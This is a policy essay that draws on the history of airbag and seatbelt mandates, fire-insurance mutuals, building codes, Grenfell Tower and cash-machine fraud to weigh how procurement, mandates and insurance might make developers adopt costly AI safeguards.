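In 1988 Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six of its car lines. Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988) notes that federal requirements were due to take effect by the 1990 model year, so Chrysler would soon have had to act anyway. The government's purchase order probably helped Ford start offering airbags earlier and gave the industry useful evidence, but nobody can say how much later airbags would have spread without it.

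Airbags were also an easier case than many AI safeguards, because a company that copied the government's choice was protecting its own drivers.

### Green buildings in California

*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) gives better evidence that private buyers follow public ones. It examines Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green, usually under LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a private certificate for buildings that meet certain environmental criteria. The rules did not apply to private builders.

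Cities that pass such a rule probably already have many residents and companies that like green buildings, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading. Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared them with similar cities that had no rule, and followed private construction over time. They also used instrumental variables, which are outside influences on whether a city adopts the rule that shouldn't otherwise affect private builders.

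The researchers concluded that the rules led more private builders to use the LEED standard. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that local suppliers also invested more in green building expertise. That investment may help explain how the effect spreads. Architects have little reason to learn the standard if no client asks for it, and clients are unlikely to ask if no local architect knows it. A city that orders several green buildings gives architects a reason to learn, and private clients can then hire them.

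AI safety testing might spread in a similar way. If governments required outside tests, more companies would learn to do them, and private customers could buy them more easily. But LEED also gives the owner a certificate to show to tenants, and some green features lower the owner's energy bills. An AI safeguard that prevents harm to third parties may offer the customer neither advantage. The study also measured how many builders used the standard, not how much their buildings helped the environment.

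### What governments ask of AI suppliers

Most government rules for buying AI require tests and documents but don't reward the safest supplier. In April 2025, in memo M-25-21, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems before using them, assess their likely effects and keep monitoring them. A system is high-impact if it strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. A second memo, M-25-22, covers how agencies should buy AI, including how to avoid depending on a single supplier.

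A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It calls for suppliers of language models to provide documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. It is meant to make the models truthful and politically neutral, so a developer could satisfy it without doing anything about severe accidents.

California's 2024 purchasing guidelines ask suppliers to disclose any generative AI in their products and describe it on a standard form. In Europe, an expert group supported by the European Commission published model contract clauses for public buyers and updated them in March 2025. The clauses include terms on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, but public buyers don't have to use them.

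Such rules can keep out a supplier that has done no testing. But a supplier that qualifies gets no extra business from these documents for making a rare accident less likely. In the running example, a developer without the safeguard could fill in the same forms as one with it, and both could bid. The forms would add to both developers' costs, and b would stay at zero. A rule that made the contract depend on that specific safeguard could have a much larger effect.

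### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A large buyer can also use its purchasing power against a supplier's restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Its terms banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

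In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

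The restrictions also cover defense contractors that use Claude in their work for the department. The government relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two designations as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the department "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk under a 2018 purchasing law.

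Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

The Defense Department began moving its classified work to other suppliers before the courts had finished. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was about to complete the move. Even if Anthropic wins, it will have lost that business and may not get it back.

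The dispute was about which uses a supplier may forbid. Anthropic's limits weren't a safeguard against accidents like the one in the running example, and the department didn't object to safety testing or to filters in general. But the case shows that b can be negative. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year in profit from a contract, and the buyer will cancel it if the developer installs the $10 million safeguard. The safeguard then costs the developer $20 million a year, and the λ needed to break even rises from 50% to 100%.

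Other customers might prefer a developer that refuses such a demand, and their business could make up part of the loss. The developer could also keep the contract by selling that buyer a separate version without the safeguard. Vincent reports that the department has already begun using leading AI models adapted for the military.

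## Seatbelts and airbags

A seatbelt mostly protects the person who bought the car and that person's family, so car buyers have a stronger reason to pay for safety than most AI buyers do. Even so, seatbelts and airbags reached every American car only after the government required them.

### Ford's 1956 safety package

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with a large safety campaign. Every car came with stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that gave way slowly in a crash, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA. Buyers could add crash padding for $16, or padding and belts for $25. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

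Chevrolet advertised speed and styling, and outsold Ford. By March 1956 Ford had dropped safety from its new advertising, and the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

The sales record gives little support for the industry's view. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet. Ronan's figures favor the industry's view in one respect, since Ford's share stayed around 27% during the safety campaign and had reached about 28.5% by the end of the model year, after the advertisements had gone back to styling and speed. But that change is small, and Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year while Ford had hardly altered its own.

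Orders for the optional equipment were good for a new product. Ford said 45% of its 1956 buyers ordered padding and one in seven ordered belts, though another count was about 11% for belts. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford's suppliers were used to making about 50 belt buckles a month and now had orders for 1,000 a day, so a shortage of buckles may have held sales down.

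Still, more than 85% of buyers went without belts. Being thrown clear of the car in a crash more than doubled the risk of a serious injury, but many buyers thought it would make them safer. Buyers also couldn't tell a good belt from a bad one. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, tried 39 brands in 1956 and found that two-thirds failed minimum standards, including belts that carmakers offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The carmakers' association had opposed a plan for a common standard as "premature".

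Ronan blames Ford's retreat for 200,000 unnecessary deaths over the next ten years. That figure is surely too high, because it assumes that belts in every car would have halved road deaths, but most people didn't wear them even decades later.

### The fight over automatic restraints

In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. The first Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) took effect in January 1968 and required seatbelts. Several states already required them in front seats, and carmakers had already begun to fit them. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, estimates that belts cost $128 per car in 1968, in 2019 dollars, including $83 for equipment that carmakers supplied voluntarily.

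The government could require carmakers to install seatbelts but couldn't get most drivers to wear them. In the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans did. To protect people who didn't buckle up, NHTSA had been looking since 1969 at "passive" restraints, which work without any action by the occupant. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, a 1972 version of the resulting rule required full passive protection in cars built after August 1975. After several revisions, a 1977 version let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, starting with 1982 models.

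Carmakers tried interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated them, and in 1974 Congress banned any rule that required them. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew the 1977 rule. According to a case outline from LSU, it did so because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that owners could disconnect.

State Farm, a large car insurer, sued to get the rule back. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA couldn't drop the rule without a proper explanation. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone, but the Court didn't order anyone to install them.

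State Farm had reason to want stricter regulation because it paid for the crashes. A discount for cars with airbags would have changed little, since carmakers sold almost none. A federal rule would reduce injuries in every new car, including the ones its customers hit. Trout counts lobbying for stricter rules as one way insurers can reduce losses. Competition weakens this motive because insurers eventually have to pass lower claims on to customers as lower premiums, but State Farm is a mutual, so its customers gain either way.

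In 1984 the Transportation Department ruled that all new cars would need airbags or automatic belts after 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for such laws. Many states passed them, but not enough of the laws qualified to cancel the rule.

Drivers also disliked the automatic belts, which Dudley (1998) says were awkward. This helped airbags, because under the rule a carmaker that didn't install an airbag had to install an automatic belt. Before the rule, it could sell a cheaper car with ordinary belts instead. In Simons's figures, the share of new cars with a driver's airbag rose from 3% in the 1989 model year to 26% in 1990 and 99.5% in 1995. NHTSA didn't require airbags in all cars until the 1998 model year. Simons attributes the whole cost of airbags to regulation because carmakers introduced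 them after the government proposed its rule, but customers' preferences clearly sped up the last part of the change.

### How a mandate changes the cost

If one carmaker adds an expensive safety device, it has to accept a lower profit or raise its price and risk losing price-conscious customers to rivals. Ford faced this problem in 1956. Belts cost it about $5 each, so putting five in each of the 1.5 million cars it hoped to sell would have cost about $37.5 million. When the law makes every carmaker install the device, all their costs rise together and customers can't avoid the higher price by switching brands, so carmakers can pass on most of the cost.

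A mandate also guarantees large production runs. The driver's airbags in the government's 1985 fleet order cost about $1,050 per car, or about $2,160 in 2019 dollars. NHTSA's contractors later took apart 1987 cars, priced each part of the airbag system, added 51% for fixed costs and dealers' margins, and arrived at $529. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 51% reflects a carmaker's whole business rather than a single order of 5,000 cars.

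Suppliers also learn to make a device more cheaply as they make more of it. Simons describes this with a learning curve:

**C = C₀ (V / V₀)^(log₂ r)**

Here C₀ is the cost of each unit when total production so far is V₀, C is the cost when total production reaches V, and r is the fraction of the cost that remains each time total production doubles. Simons uses r = 0.93 for most equipment, so each doubling cuts the cost by 7%, compared with 4% for belts and 13% for antilock brakes. He estimates, for example, that padding to protect heads cost $20.04 per car in 1999, when carmakers had fitted it to 3 million vehicles, and $12.35 in 2019, when they had fitted it to 306 million.

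The table gives Simons's estimates for the average new car, in 2019 dollars. The airbag column averages in the cars that had none.

| Model year | Belts | Front airbags | Cars with a driver's airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $128 | $0 | 0% |
| 1980 | $173 | $0 | 0% |
| 1990 | $268 | $117 | 26% |
| 1996 | $161 | $539 | almost 100% |
| 2007 | $210 | $389 | 100% |
| 2019 | $205 | $365 | 100% |

Belts were most expensive around 1990 because many cars had automatic ones. Later belts cost more than those of 1996 partly because carmakers added devices that tighten the belt in a crash. The cost of a pair of airbags fell by about a third between the mid-1990s and 2019, even though carmakers added sensors to protect children and small adults. Simons notes that part of the drop may have come from an easier crash test.

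### Who saved money

All the equipment covered by federal safety standards added $2,428 to the average car in 2019, about 9% of its price. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) estimate that the equipment cost $1.05 trillion for cars and light trucks from 1968 to 2019, including the extra fuel that heavier vehicles burn. It saved $3.7 trillion in medical bills, lost work, property damage and other economic losses. When they also count the value of longer and healthier lives, the benefits come to $17.3 trillion.

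The safer car was therefore much cheaper for society, even in purely financial terms. It was also cheaper for car owners if they would otherwise have paid more than 28% of the $3.7 trillion, directly or through their insurance premiums. That seems likely, though some of the savings went to employers, taxpayers and other road users. The safer car was never cheaper for carmakers to build, but it became a reasonable product to sell because customers paid for the equipment and rivals had to install it too.

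Carmakers supplied a good deal of safety equipment without a mandate. Simons and colleagues class 44% of the cost of safety equipment as voluntary. But each dollar spent on required equipment produced about $19 of benefits, counting longer and healthier lives, compared with $14 for each dollar spent voluntarily.

NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. The U.S. Department of Transportation credits belts and airbags alone with preventing 425,000 deaths since it first required them. Both estimates come from regulators assessing their own rules, though the first also counts technologies that carmakers installed before any rule. Both also depend on a guess about what would have happened without the equipment.

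### Crash-test ratings

Crash-test ratings let customers reward a carmaker for doing more than the law requires. NHTSA began publishing comparative crash-test results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, started its own program in 1995. The institute says it wanted to encourage designs that go beyond the federal standards.

The ratings seem to reflect real differences in safety. In the institute's research, drivers of vehicles rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated "poor".

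Carmakers also changed their designs to get better ratings, though sometimes only in the parts of the car that the institute tested. In 2012 the institute began crashing the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute then began to rate the passenger's side too.

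Evidence that ratings change sales is less direct. Carmakers are unlikely to have paid for those redesigns unless they expected customers to notice the scores, but that doesn't show how many customers did.

The effect on premiums is also indirect. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports growing evidence that newer safety technology reduces claims. But insurers usually price a car model on its claims record, which includes theft and repairs, rather than on its crash-test score. A bumper sensor may prevent some crashes but make repairs after the others more expensive.

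### Do safer cars make drivers careless?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers had cancelled out the benefits of the new standards. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful and may drive faster. This resembles the moral hazard created by insurance, except that a seatbelt reduces the injury itself rather than shifting its cost to an insurer.

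Peltzman used yearly data from 1947 to 1965 to relate the US death rate to income, speed, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected the death rate for the years after the standards arrived and compared it with the actual rate. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment, but Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths. His yearly data suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that there were more pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents.

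If he was right, greater danger to strangers offset part of the safety that carmakers had given their customers. But he had only 19 years of data to estimate the effects of six influences, so a modest error in any one estimate could have thrown off the projection. He also couldn't compare places with and without the standards, because they applied to the whole country at once.

State belt laws made a better test possible because states passed them in different years. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav followed all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1983 to 1997. They could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes in the others.

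The study looked only at changes in belt use that came from seatbelt laws. People may buckle up more when the roads become more dangerous, so simply comparing belt use with deaths could make belts look less useful than they are. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else.

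Cohen and Einav found that each 10-percentage-point rise in belt use reduced deaths among people in cars by about 1.35%. They found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if drivers had become more reckless. This is stronger evidence than Peltzman's, at least for belts.

Their estimate of the benefit was still much smaller than the government's. NHTSA estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%, so a rise in use from 50% to 60% should reduce deaths by about 6%. One likely explanation is that people who obey a new belt law are more careful drivers than those who ignore it, and would have had fewer serious crashes anyway.

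### What carries over to AI

A mandate could spread the cost of an AI safeguard in much the same way. Suppose the safeguard in the running example, which costs $10 million a year, takes $8 million to develop and test and $2 million to run. If a law made all five developers adopt it, one supplier could do the development and testing for all of them. Each developer would then pay $1.6 million a year for its share of that work and $2 million to run the safeguard. The total of $3.6 million is less than the $6 million a year that the safeguard saves a developer with a λ of 30%, so each developer would want to keep it even if the law were later repealed.

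This works only if the same safeguard suits different models. A separate filter that reads text might suit them, but a probe that uses one model's internal calculations would need new work for each model.

AI developers may also rely less on mass production to lower costs. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its filters from 23.7% to about 1% in a year by redesigning them. At the 7% learning rate that Simons uses for most car equipment, a drop that large would take more than 40 doublings of total production. But when designs change this fast, a rule that specifies one design could soon force developers to keep an outdated one.

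Safety is far easier to measure for cars than for AI systems because researchers have plenty of crashes to study but few severe AI accidents. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts 39,254 deaths and 2.42 million injuries that year. A device that prevented 10% of the deaths would save about 3,900 people a year, while chance alone would typically change the total by only about 200. Researchers still have to allow for changes in driving.

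Test scores for AI models could fill part of that gap, but developers might respond to them as carmakers did with the small SUVs. A developer that expects customers to compare scores has a reason to fix the failures that the tests cover and leave similar ones alone. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

Insurers would also have less reason to sue the regulator of AI developers. State Farm needed safer cars because it couldn't stop covering crashes and remain a car insurer. A business insurer can exclude AI from its policies and no longer worry about how safe the models are.

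Seatbelts and airbags mostly protect people who bought the car, insured it or chose to ride in it, but a severe AI accident could mostly hurt people who neither bought the system nor chose to use it. Car safety developed more slowly for people in that position, such as pedestrians. Axios reports that pedestrians make up more than 7,000 of the nearly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year, yet for its first four decades the government's rating program didn't score how badly a car would injure them.

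## Building codes

Fire can spread from one building to the next, so a careless owner can ruin a neighbor. But the owner usually loses something too, which gives owners more reason to take precautions than most AI developers have. Buildings have become safer in two ways. Insurers can charge less for a safer building, and governments can set a building code, a legal minimum that owners must meet whether or not it saves them money.

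### The factory mutuals

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woolen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium. He had installed fire doors and taken other unusual precautions, but premiums were rising for every mill regardless of its record, and the insurer refused. According to *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, from Hagley, a library of business history, Allen then founded an insurer with other local mill owners who had taken similar precautions. It charged them less and returned any money left over at the end of the year. Trout proposes this kind of company, called a mutual, for AI developers.

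One mutual couldn't afford to pay for the loss of a whole factory, so Allen started a second in 1848, and others followed around New England. Edward Atkinson, who ran the Boston mutual, described their methods in *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900). The early mutuals charged about three-quarters of what ordinary insurers charged for the same property.

The saving was enough to pay for a good deal of equipment. The Boston company's first premiums were about 1% of the value it insured, so its members saved roughly a third of a percent a year. Atkinson put the cost of automatic sprinklers at about 1% of a mill's value, which the saving would repay in three years. Pumps, pipes and hydrants cost up to another 1.5%, which would extend the period to seven or eight years. This estimate is rough because the premiums date from around 1850 and the equipment costs from 1900, and it leaves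 out the yearly refunds.

At first the members knew one another and could judge who was careful. The Boston company began with only 110 members. As the mutuals grew, they replaced this knowledge with inspections, which became quarterly after Atkinson took over in 1878. He also cancelled the insurance of mills he couldn't bring up to standard. In 1880 he told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of insurance, though two firmly opposed this. More than half of the work was done within ten years, and all of it within twenty.

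Inspection worked well because most precautions were visible. Atkinson and his chief inspector once separately graded every mill on a scale of one to five. They differed by two points on one mill and by one point on fewer than ten. But equipment that looked right could still be useless. Some fire hose makers advised mill owners to hang up cheap hose just to satisfy the insurance inspectors.

Fires were also common enough for the mutuals to learn from them. When Atkinson sorted 30 years of records by cause, broken lanterns stood out. He examined the lanterns in the mills, found none that was safe, and worked with a manufacturer for five years to produce a better one. Oils that could ignite by themselves were the next major cause. The mutuals tested the oils and threatened to publish warnings about the bad ones. Several members told Atkinson that they saved more on lubricating oil in the next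 two years than they paid for insurance.

They learned much less from large fires. Atkinson divided the mills into ten classes to compare losses with premiums, but only three classes had enough mills for a reliable comparison. In the others, one big fire could distort the average for years. He used the figures as a guide and relied heavily on what the inspectors saw.

The members had good reason to cooperate, because they paid for one another's fires. If the mutual ran short, it could charge each member up to five times the premium in extra payments, though no mutual had to do so in the 50 years that Atkinson describes. Members who broke the rules could lose their insurance.

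Atkinson was proud of the system and not a neutral source. Losses were also low partly because the mutuals chose good mills, rather than improving bad ones. Paper mills are a better test of whether the system made mills safer, because the mutuals kept insuring many of them despite very heavy losses. They raised the premiums and pressed the owners to rebuild, and for the next ten years Atkinson's company had no paper-mill loss above $5,000.

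Ordinary insurers were slow to copy any of this. Dalit Baranoff explains in a history of American fire insurance that competition made them set premiums by their short-term costs, and that local agents relied on their own impressions of a property. Some insurers began to charge more for defects such as missing fire doors, and less for improvements, only in the 1880s, when agents in each city formed boards that fixed prices together. The boards could pool data that no single insurer could afford to collect, but they were also cartels, and 19 states had banned them by 1906.

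### Dangerous neighbors

In 1900 the factory mutuals covered about 4% of the insured fire risk in the United States. Atkinson thought their method could spread to other industries, but not to crowded city districts, where an owner might have "a very dangerous neighbor" and no control over him.

He had tried to stop one such neighbor from being built in Boston. It rested on cast-iron girders that he thought would fail in a fire, so he wrote to the mayor and predicted how the fire would spread. The city's inspector agreed that the building was dangerous, but it met the law, so the work continued. Insurers charged very high premiums, which reflected the danger but did not remove it, and tenants would pay only low rents. Seven years later a fire began there, destroyed the building opposite and killed several people.

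Neighbors can also fail to make an improvement that would save them all money. In the 1880s Atkinson proposed a network of pumps and rooftop hydrants for New York's dry goods district, about 100 acres of warehouses and shops. He estimated the cost at $750,000. Owners there paid at least $1.5 million a year in fire premiums, so a 10% cut would have saved them $150,000 a year and covered the cost in five years, not counting running expenses. But an owner who put hydrants on one roof would have protected the whole block and paid for it alone. Atkinson was still recommending the plan in 1900.

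Insurers could address this by supporting laws as well as offering discounts. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how the insurance industry founded laboratories to study fire and other risks, published safety guidelines, and campaigned for legal reform, much as State Farm later did over airbags.

### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew devastated south Florida in 1992 and exposed 20 years of worsening construction and lax inspection. Florida replaced its local rules with a strict statewide code, fully in force in 2001. The code drew heavily on wind engineering and applied to all new homes.

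*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) tested whether Florida's code worked by comparing insured wind losses in homes built before and after the change. According to The Journalist's Resource, the data covered about one in eight Florida homes and 593,663 claims, worth more than $8 billion, between 2001 and 2010. Seven hurricanes struck the state in those years.

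Homes built under the new code suffered 53% less damage. They were also less likely to produce a claim, and including this effect brought the total reduction in losses to 72%. *Building for Disaster*, by the same researchers in The Regulatory Review, reports that each extra dollar of construction cost saved between $2.67 and $7.93 over the life of a home, depending on which losses were included. Their published article puts the savings at $6 and says the code pays for itself in about eight years.

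The savings could be smaller elsewhere or in other decades, because ten years with seven hurricanes may not be typical. Some of the savings could also come from the homes' age rather than the code. A home built in 2003 has a newer roof than one built in 1990, so any comparison of this kind has to separate the two effects. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out deaths, injuries and disruption to people's lives.

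The eight-year figure also helps explain why the law may need to require a precaution even when it is profitable. A family that expects to sell its home after five years would get back only about five-eighths of the cost of stronger construction by then, even if its insurer passed on all the savings. To recover the rest, it would need the next buyer to pay more for the stronger house, and buyers can't easily see how the builder fastened the roof. A builder who expects buyers to overlook the fastening has little reason to do it well.

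Governments tend to adopt building codes after disasters, and support for them fades. Moore, Oklahoma, adopted stricter wind rules after a tornado killed 24 people there in 2013. When Simmons and his colleagues wrote in The Regulatory Review, Florida was already under pressure to weaken its code because the rules made new homes more expensive.

### California's wildfire codes

California's codes also followed a disaster, the 1991 fire in the Oakland hills. Since 2008 the state code has required new homes in areas at risk to resist fire, for example through their exterior materials.

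Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower studied homes across the United States that wildfires had reached since 2000. *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026) compares homes of different ages, in places with and without a code. If builders had been improving their homes regardless of the codes, newer homes should have survived better everywhere. The researchers instead found large differences between places and between building dates, which suggest that the codes were responsible. According to NBER's *The Effects of Mandatory Investment in Wildfire Resilience* (2022), a California home built under the code after 2008 was 40% less likely to burn down in a wildfire than one built in 1990.

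Few owners take these precautions without a rule. The Lever's *Protecting Homes From The Next Climate Firestorm* quotes Baylis and Boomhower's view that the low take-up is "likely driven by market failures". They list three: people misjudge the risk, insurance doesn't fully reward the precaution, and part of the benefit goes to somebody else. After comparing costs and benefits, they rejected the explanation that the precautions aren't worth the money.

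A burning house can ignite the house beside it with heat and embers, and Baylis and Boomhower found that the codes also helped neighboring homes survive. Suppose that building a fire-resistant house costs an extra $12,000 and prevents $10,000 of expected losses to its owner and $5,000 to the neighbors. An owner who counts only their own $10,000 won't pay for it. If the law requires everyone on the street to build this way, each household spends $12,000 and avoids $15,000 of expected losses, because its neighbors' houses are fire-resistant too.

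Buyers do give safety some weight, however. The Department of Energy's *Wildfire Risk and Home Prices* presents evidence that buyers paid about $15,000 more for homes built under the code in areas where the state fights wildfires, and about $11,000 more in areas where local departments do. That is close to the extra cost of a better roof on a new house. The code itself may have helped, because buyers can now tell something about how well a house resists fire from when it was built.

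The same price increase would cover only about a fifth of the $62,760 cost of fully refitting an older house. Builders can therefore recover the cost of safety much more easily than the owners of existing homes, which make up most of the homes in danger.

### Alabama's insurance discounts

Alabama has tried to strengthen existing homes without requiring owners to act. The insurance industry's research institute for building safety runs a voluntary standard, FORTIFIED, for homes that can withstand high winds and heavy rain. The basic level covers the roof, and higher levels add further protection. *Resilience in Alabama* (Powell, 2025) lists three parts of the state's approach: discounts that insurers must give for certified homes, grants for owners who upgrade, and an addition to home insurance policies for FORTIFIED roofs.

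The standard spread slowly at first, then quickly. Powell counts 4 certified homes in 2010, 333 in 2014, 18,864 in 2020 and 52,805 in 2024. Alabama has spent $100 million on more than 10,000 grants, an average of just under $10,000. Most of the certified homes were therefore certified without one of these grants, but the grants may have helped roofers learn the standard, as the green building rules did for Californian architects.

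How quickly the insurance discount covers the owner's cost depends mostly on when the owner replaces the roof. Suppose a FORTIFIED roof costs $10,000 and cuts the owner's premium by $600 a year. An owner who replaces a sound roof breaks even in almost 17 years. If the old roof needed replacing anyway, and the FORTIFIED one adds only $2,500 to the bill, the owner breaks even in just over four years. With a grant for the full $10,000, the owner saves money from the first year.

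Hurricane Sally tested the program in September 2020, when it hit the Alabama coast as a strong Category 2 storm. The University of Alabama's insurance research center, which Powell directs, later examined the claims for the state's insurance department. Culverhouse College of Business' *CRIR Study Reveals Hurricane Sally's Effects On Fortified Homes* reports that homes with the basic FORTIFIED roof had 73% fewer claims than ordinary homes, and that their claims were 15% smaller. Together, these figures imply total losses were about 77% lower.

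Owners who choose a voluntary standard may also maintain their homes better, which would exaggerate the roof's effect. But Powell told the Oklahoma Insurance Department that the results matched laboratory tests, which owners' habits can't affect.

The study also shows why the discount matters. If every affected home in the two coastal counties had met the standard, insurers would have saved up to $112 million and homeowners almost $35 million in deductibles, according to WBHM's *Alabama study reveals hurricane resilience programs are paying off for homeowners*. Without a discount, owners would have received only about 24% of the savings. This internalized share is lower than the developer's 30% in the running example, even though the owners live in the houses.

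The discount passes some of the insurers' savings on to the owner. It didn't pass on all of them in this storm, since insurers' losses on certified homes fell by 51–72% even as a share of the reduced premiums. But insurers also give the discount in years without a hurricane, so we can't tell from one storm whether it is too small.

### Discounts or mandates

The factory mutuals and Alabama could give owners a reason to take precautions because inspectors could check the work, and losses came often enough, or engineers understood them well enough, to justify lower premiums. A building code does more where buyers don't notice the precaution or where much of the benefit goes to neighbors. Even an accurate insurance discount can't reward an owner for preventing damage that the insurer would never have paid for.

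Severe AI accidents are rare and could mostly hurt outsiders, like a fire that spreads to the neighbors. This is a reason for a legal minimum standard of safety, which can also make a safeguard cheaper, as it did for airbags.

Regulators have to know what to require before they can write a code, though. Florida's officials could draw on decades of wind engineering, and AI regulators have nothing comparable. Codes for new buildings also don't change old ones. That might be a smaller problem for AI, since companies replace their models every few months, but anyone who has downloaded an older model can keep using it.

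### Grenfell Tower

A strict building code doesn't protect people if builders can get around it. *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation of a Statewide Building Code*, a study of Florida, points out that a code's benefit depends on both what it requires and how seriously local officials enforce it.

On June 14, 2017, a fire started in a fridge on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. It climbed the outside of the building and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the tower in metal panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

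The residents hadn't chosen the panels and couldn't have judged them. Even designers depend on fire tests to learn how a product will behave in a building. The inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that three manufacturers had deliberately manipulated fire tests and misrepresented the results to sell combustible materials, according to Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report*. Arconic made the panels, and Celotex and Kingspan made insulation.

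The organizations that should have caught this had commercial reasons not to check closely. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, issued misleading certificates for Arconic's panel and for one of Kingspan's insulation products. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the inquiry's explanation that the board failed to reconcile its need "to attract and retain customers" with rigorous, independent checks. The inquiry also blamed a lack of technical skill among the board's staff.

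Building control, the service that checks whether construction follows the code, had a similar weakness. In England a builder could choose a private inspector instead of the local council, and pay that inspector's fees. The inquiry found that the largest private inspector, the National House Building Council, had failed to keep this work free of commercial pressure. But the local council's own inspectors were responsible for checking Grenfell Tower, and they missed the danger. Removing the fee would not have been enough unless inspectors also understood the materials.

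AI verifiers that developers choose and pay would face the same pressure as the British certifiers. The factory mutuals, by contrast, tested fire hose themselves after finding cheap hose in the mills, and gave their members the names of trustworthy makers. They jointly funded a laboratory whose experts had no financial interest in the products, and they would have to pay for the fire if those experts approved a hose that burst.

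## Cybersecurity

A computer security measure that works this year may fail next year because criminals look for ways around it, whereas fire sprinklers don't face an adversary that adapts. Software also resembles AI in that its makers change it constantly, buyers can't easily see how secure it is, and the contract usually disclaims responsibility for damage. When thieves steal a company's customer records, much of the harm falls on the customers, so the company's security spending depends heavily on its internalized share of the harm, λ.

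### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

In 1980 a bank customer in New York denied making a cash-machine withdrawal, and the bank's expert said she must have made it. The court believed the customer. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed electronic withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British courts demanded less of banks, which often refused to refund customers.

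In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson found that most cash machine fraud came from faulty implementation and bad management, not from broken codes. Clerks issued extra cards, technicians stole card details with test equipment, and thieves took new cards from the mail. Some machines printed the full account number on the receipt, so a thief could watch a customer type the PIN, pick up the discarded receipt and make a working card.

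Banks could fix many of these faults cheaply, but only some had a reason to. Suppose a £200,000 change would prevent £1 million of false withdrawals. A bank that must refund all of them would gain £800,000 by making the change, while a bank that refunds only a tenth of them would lose £100,000.

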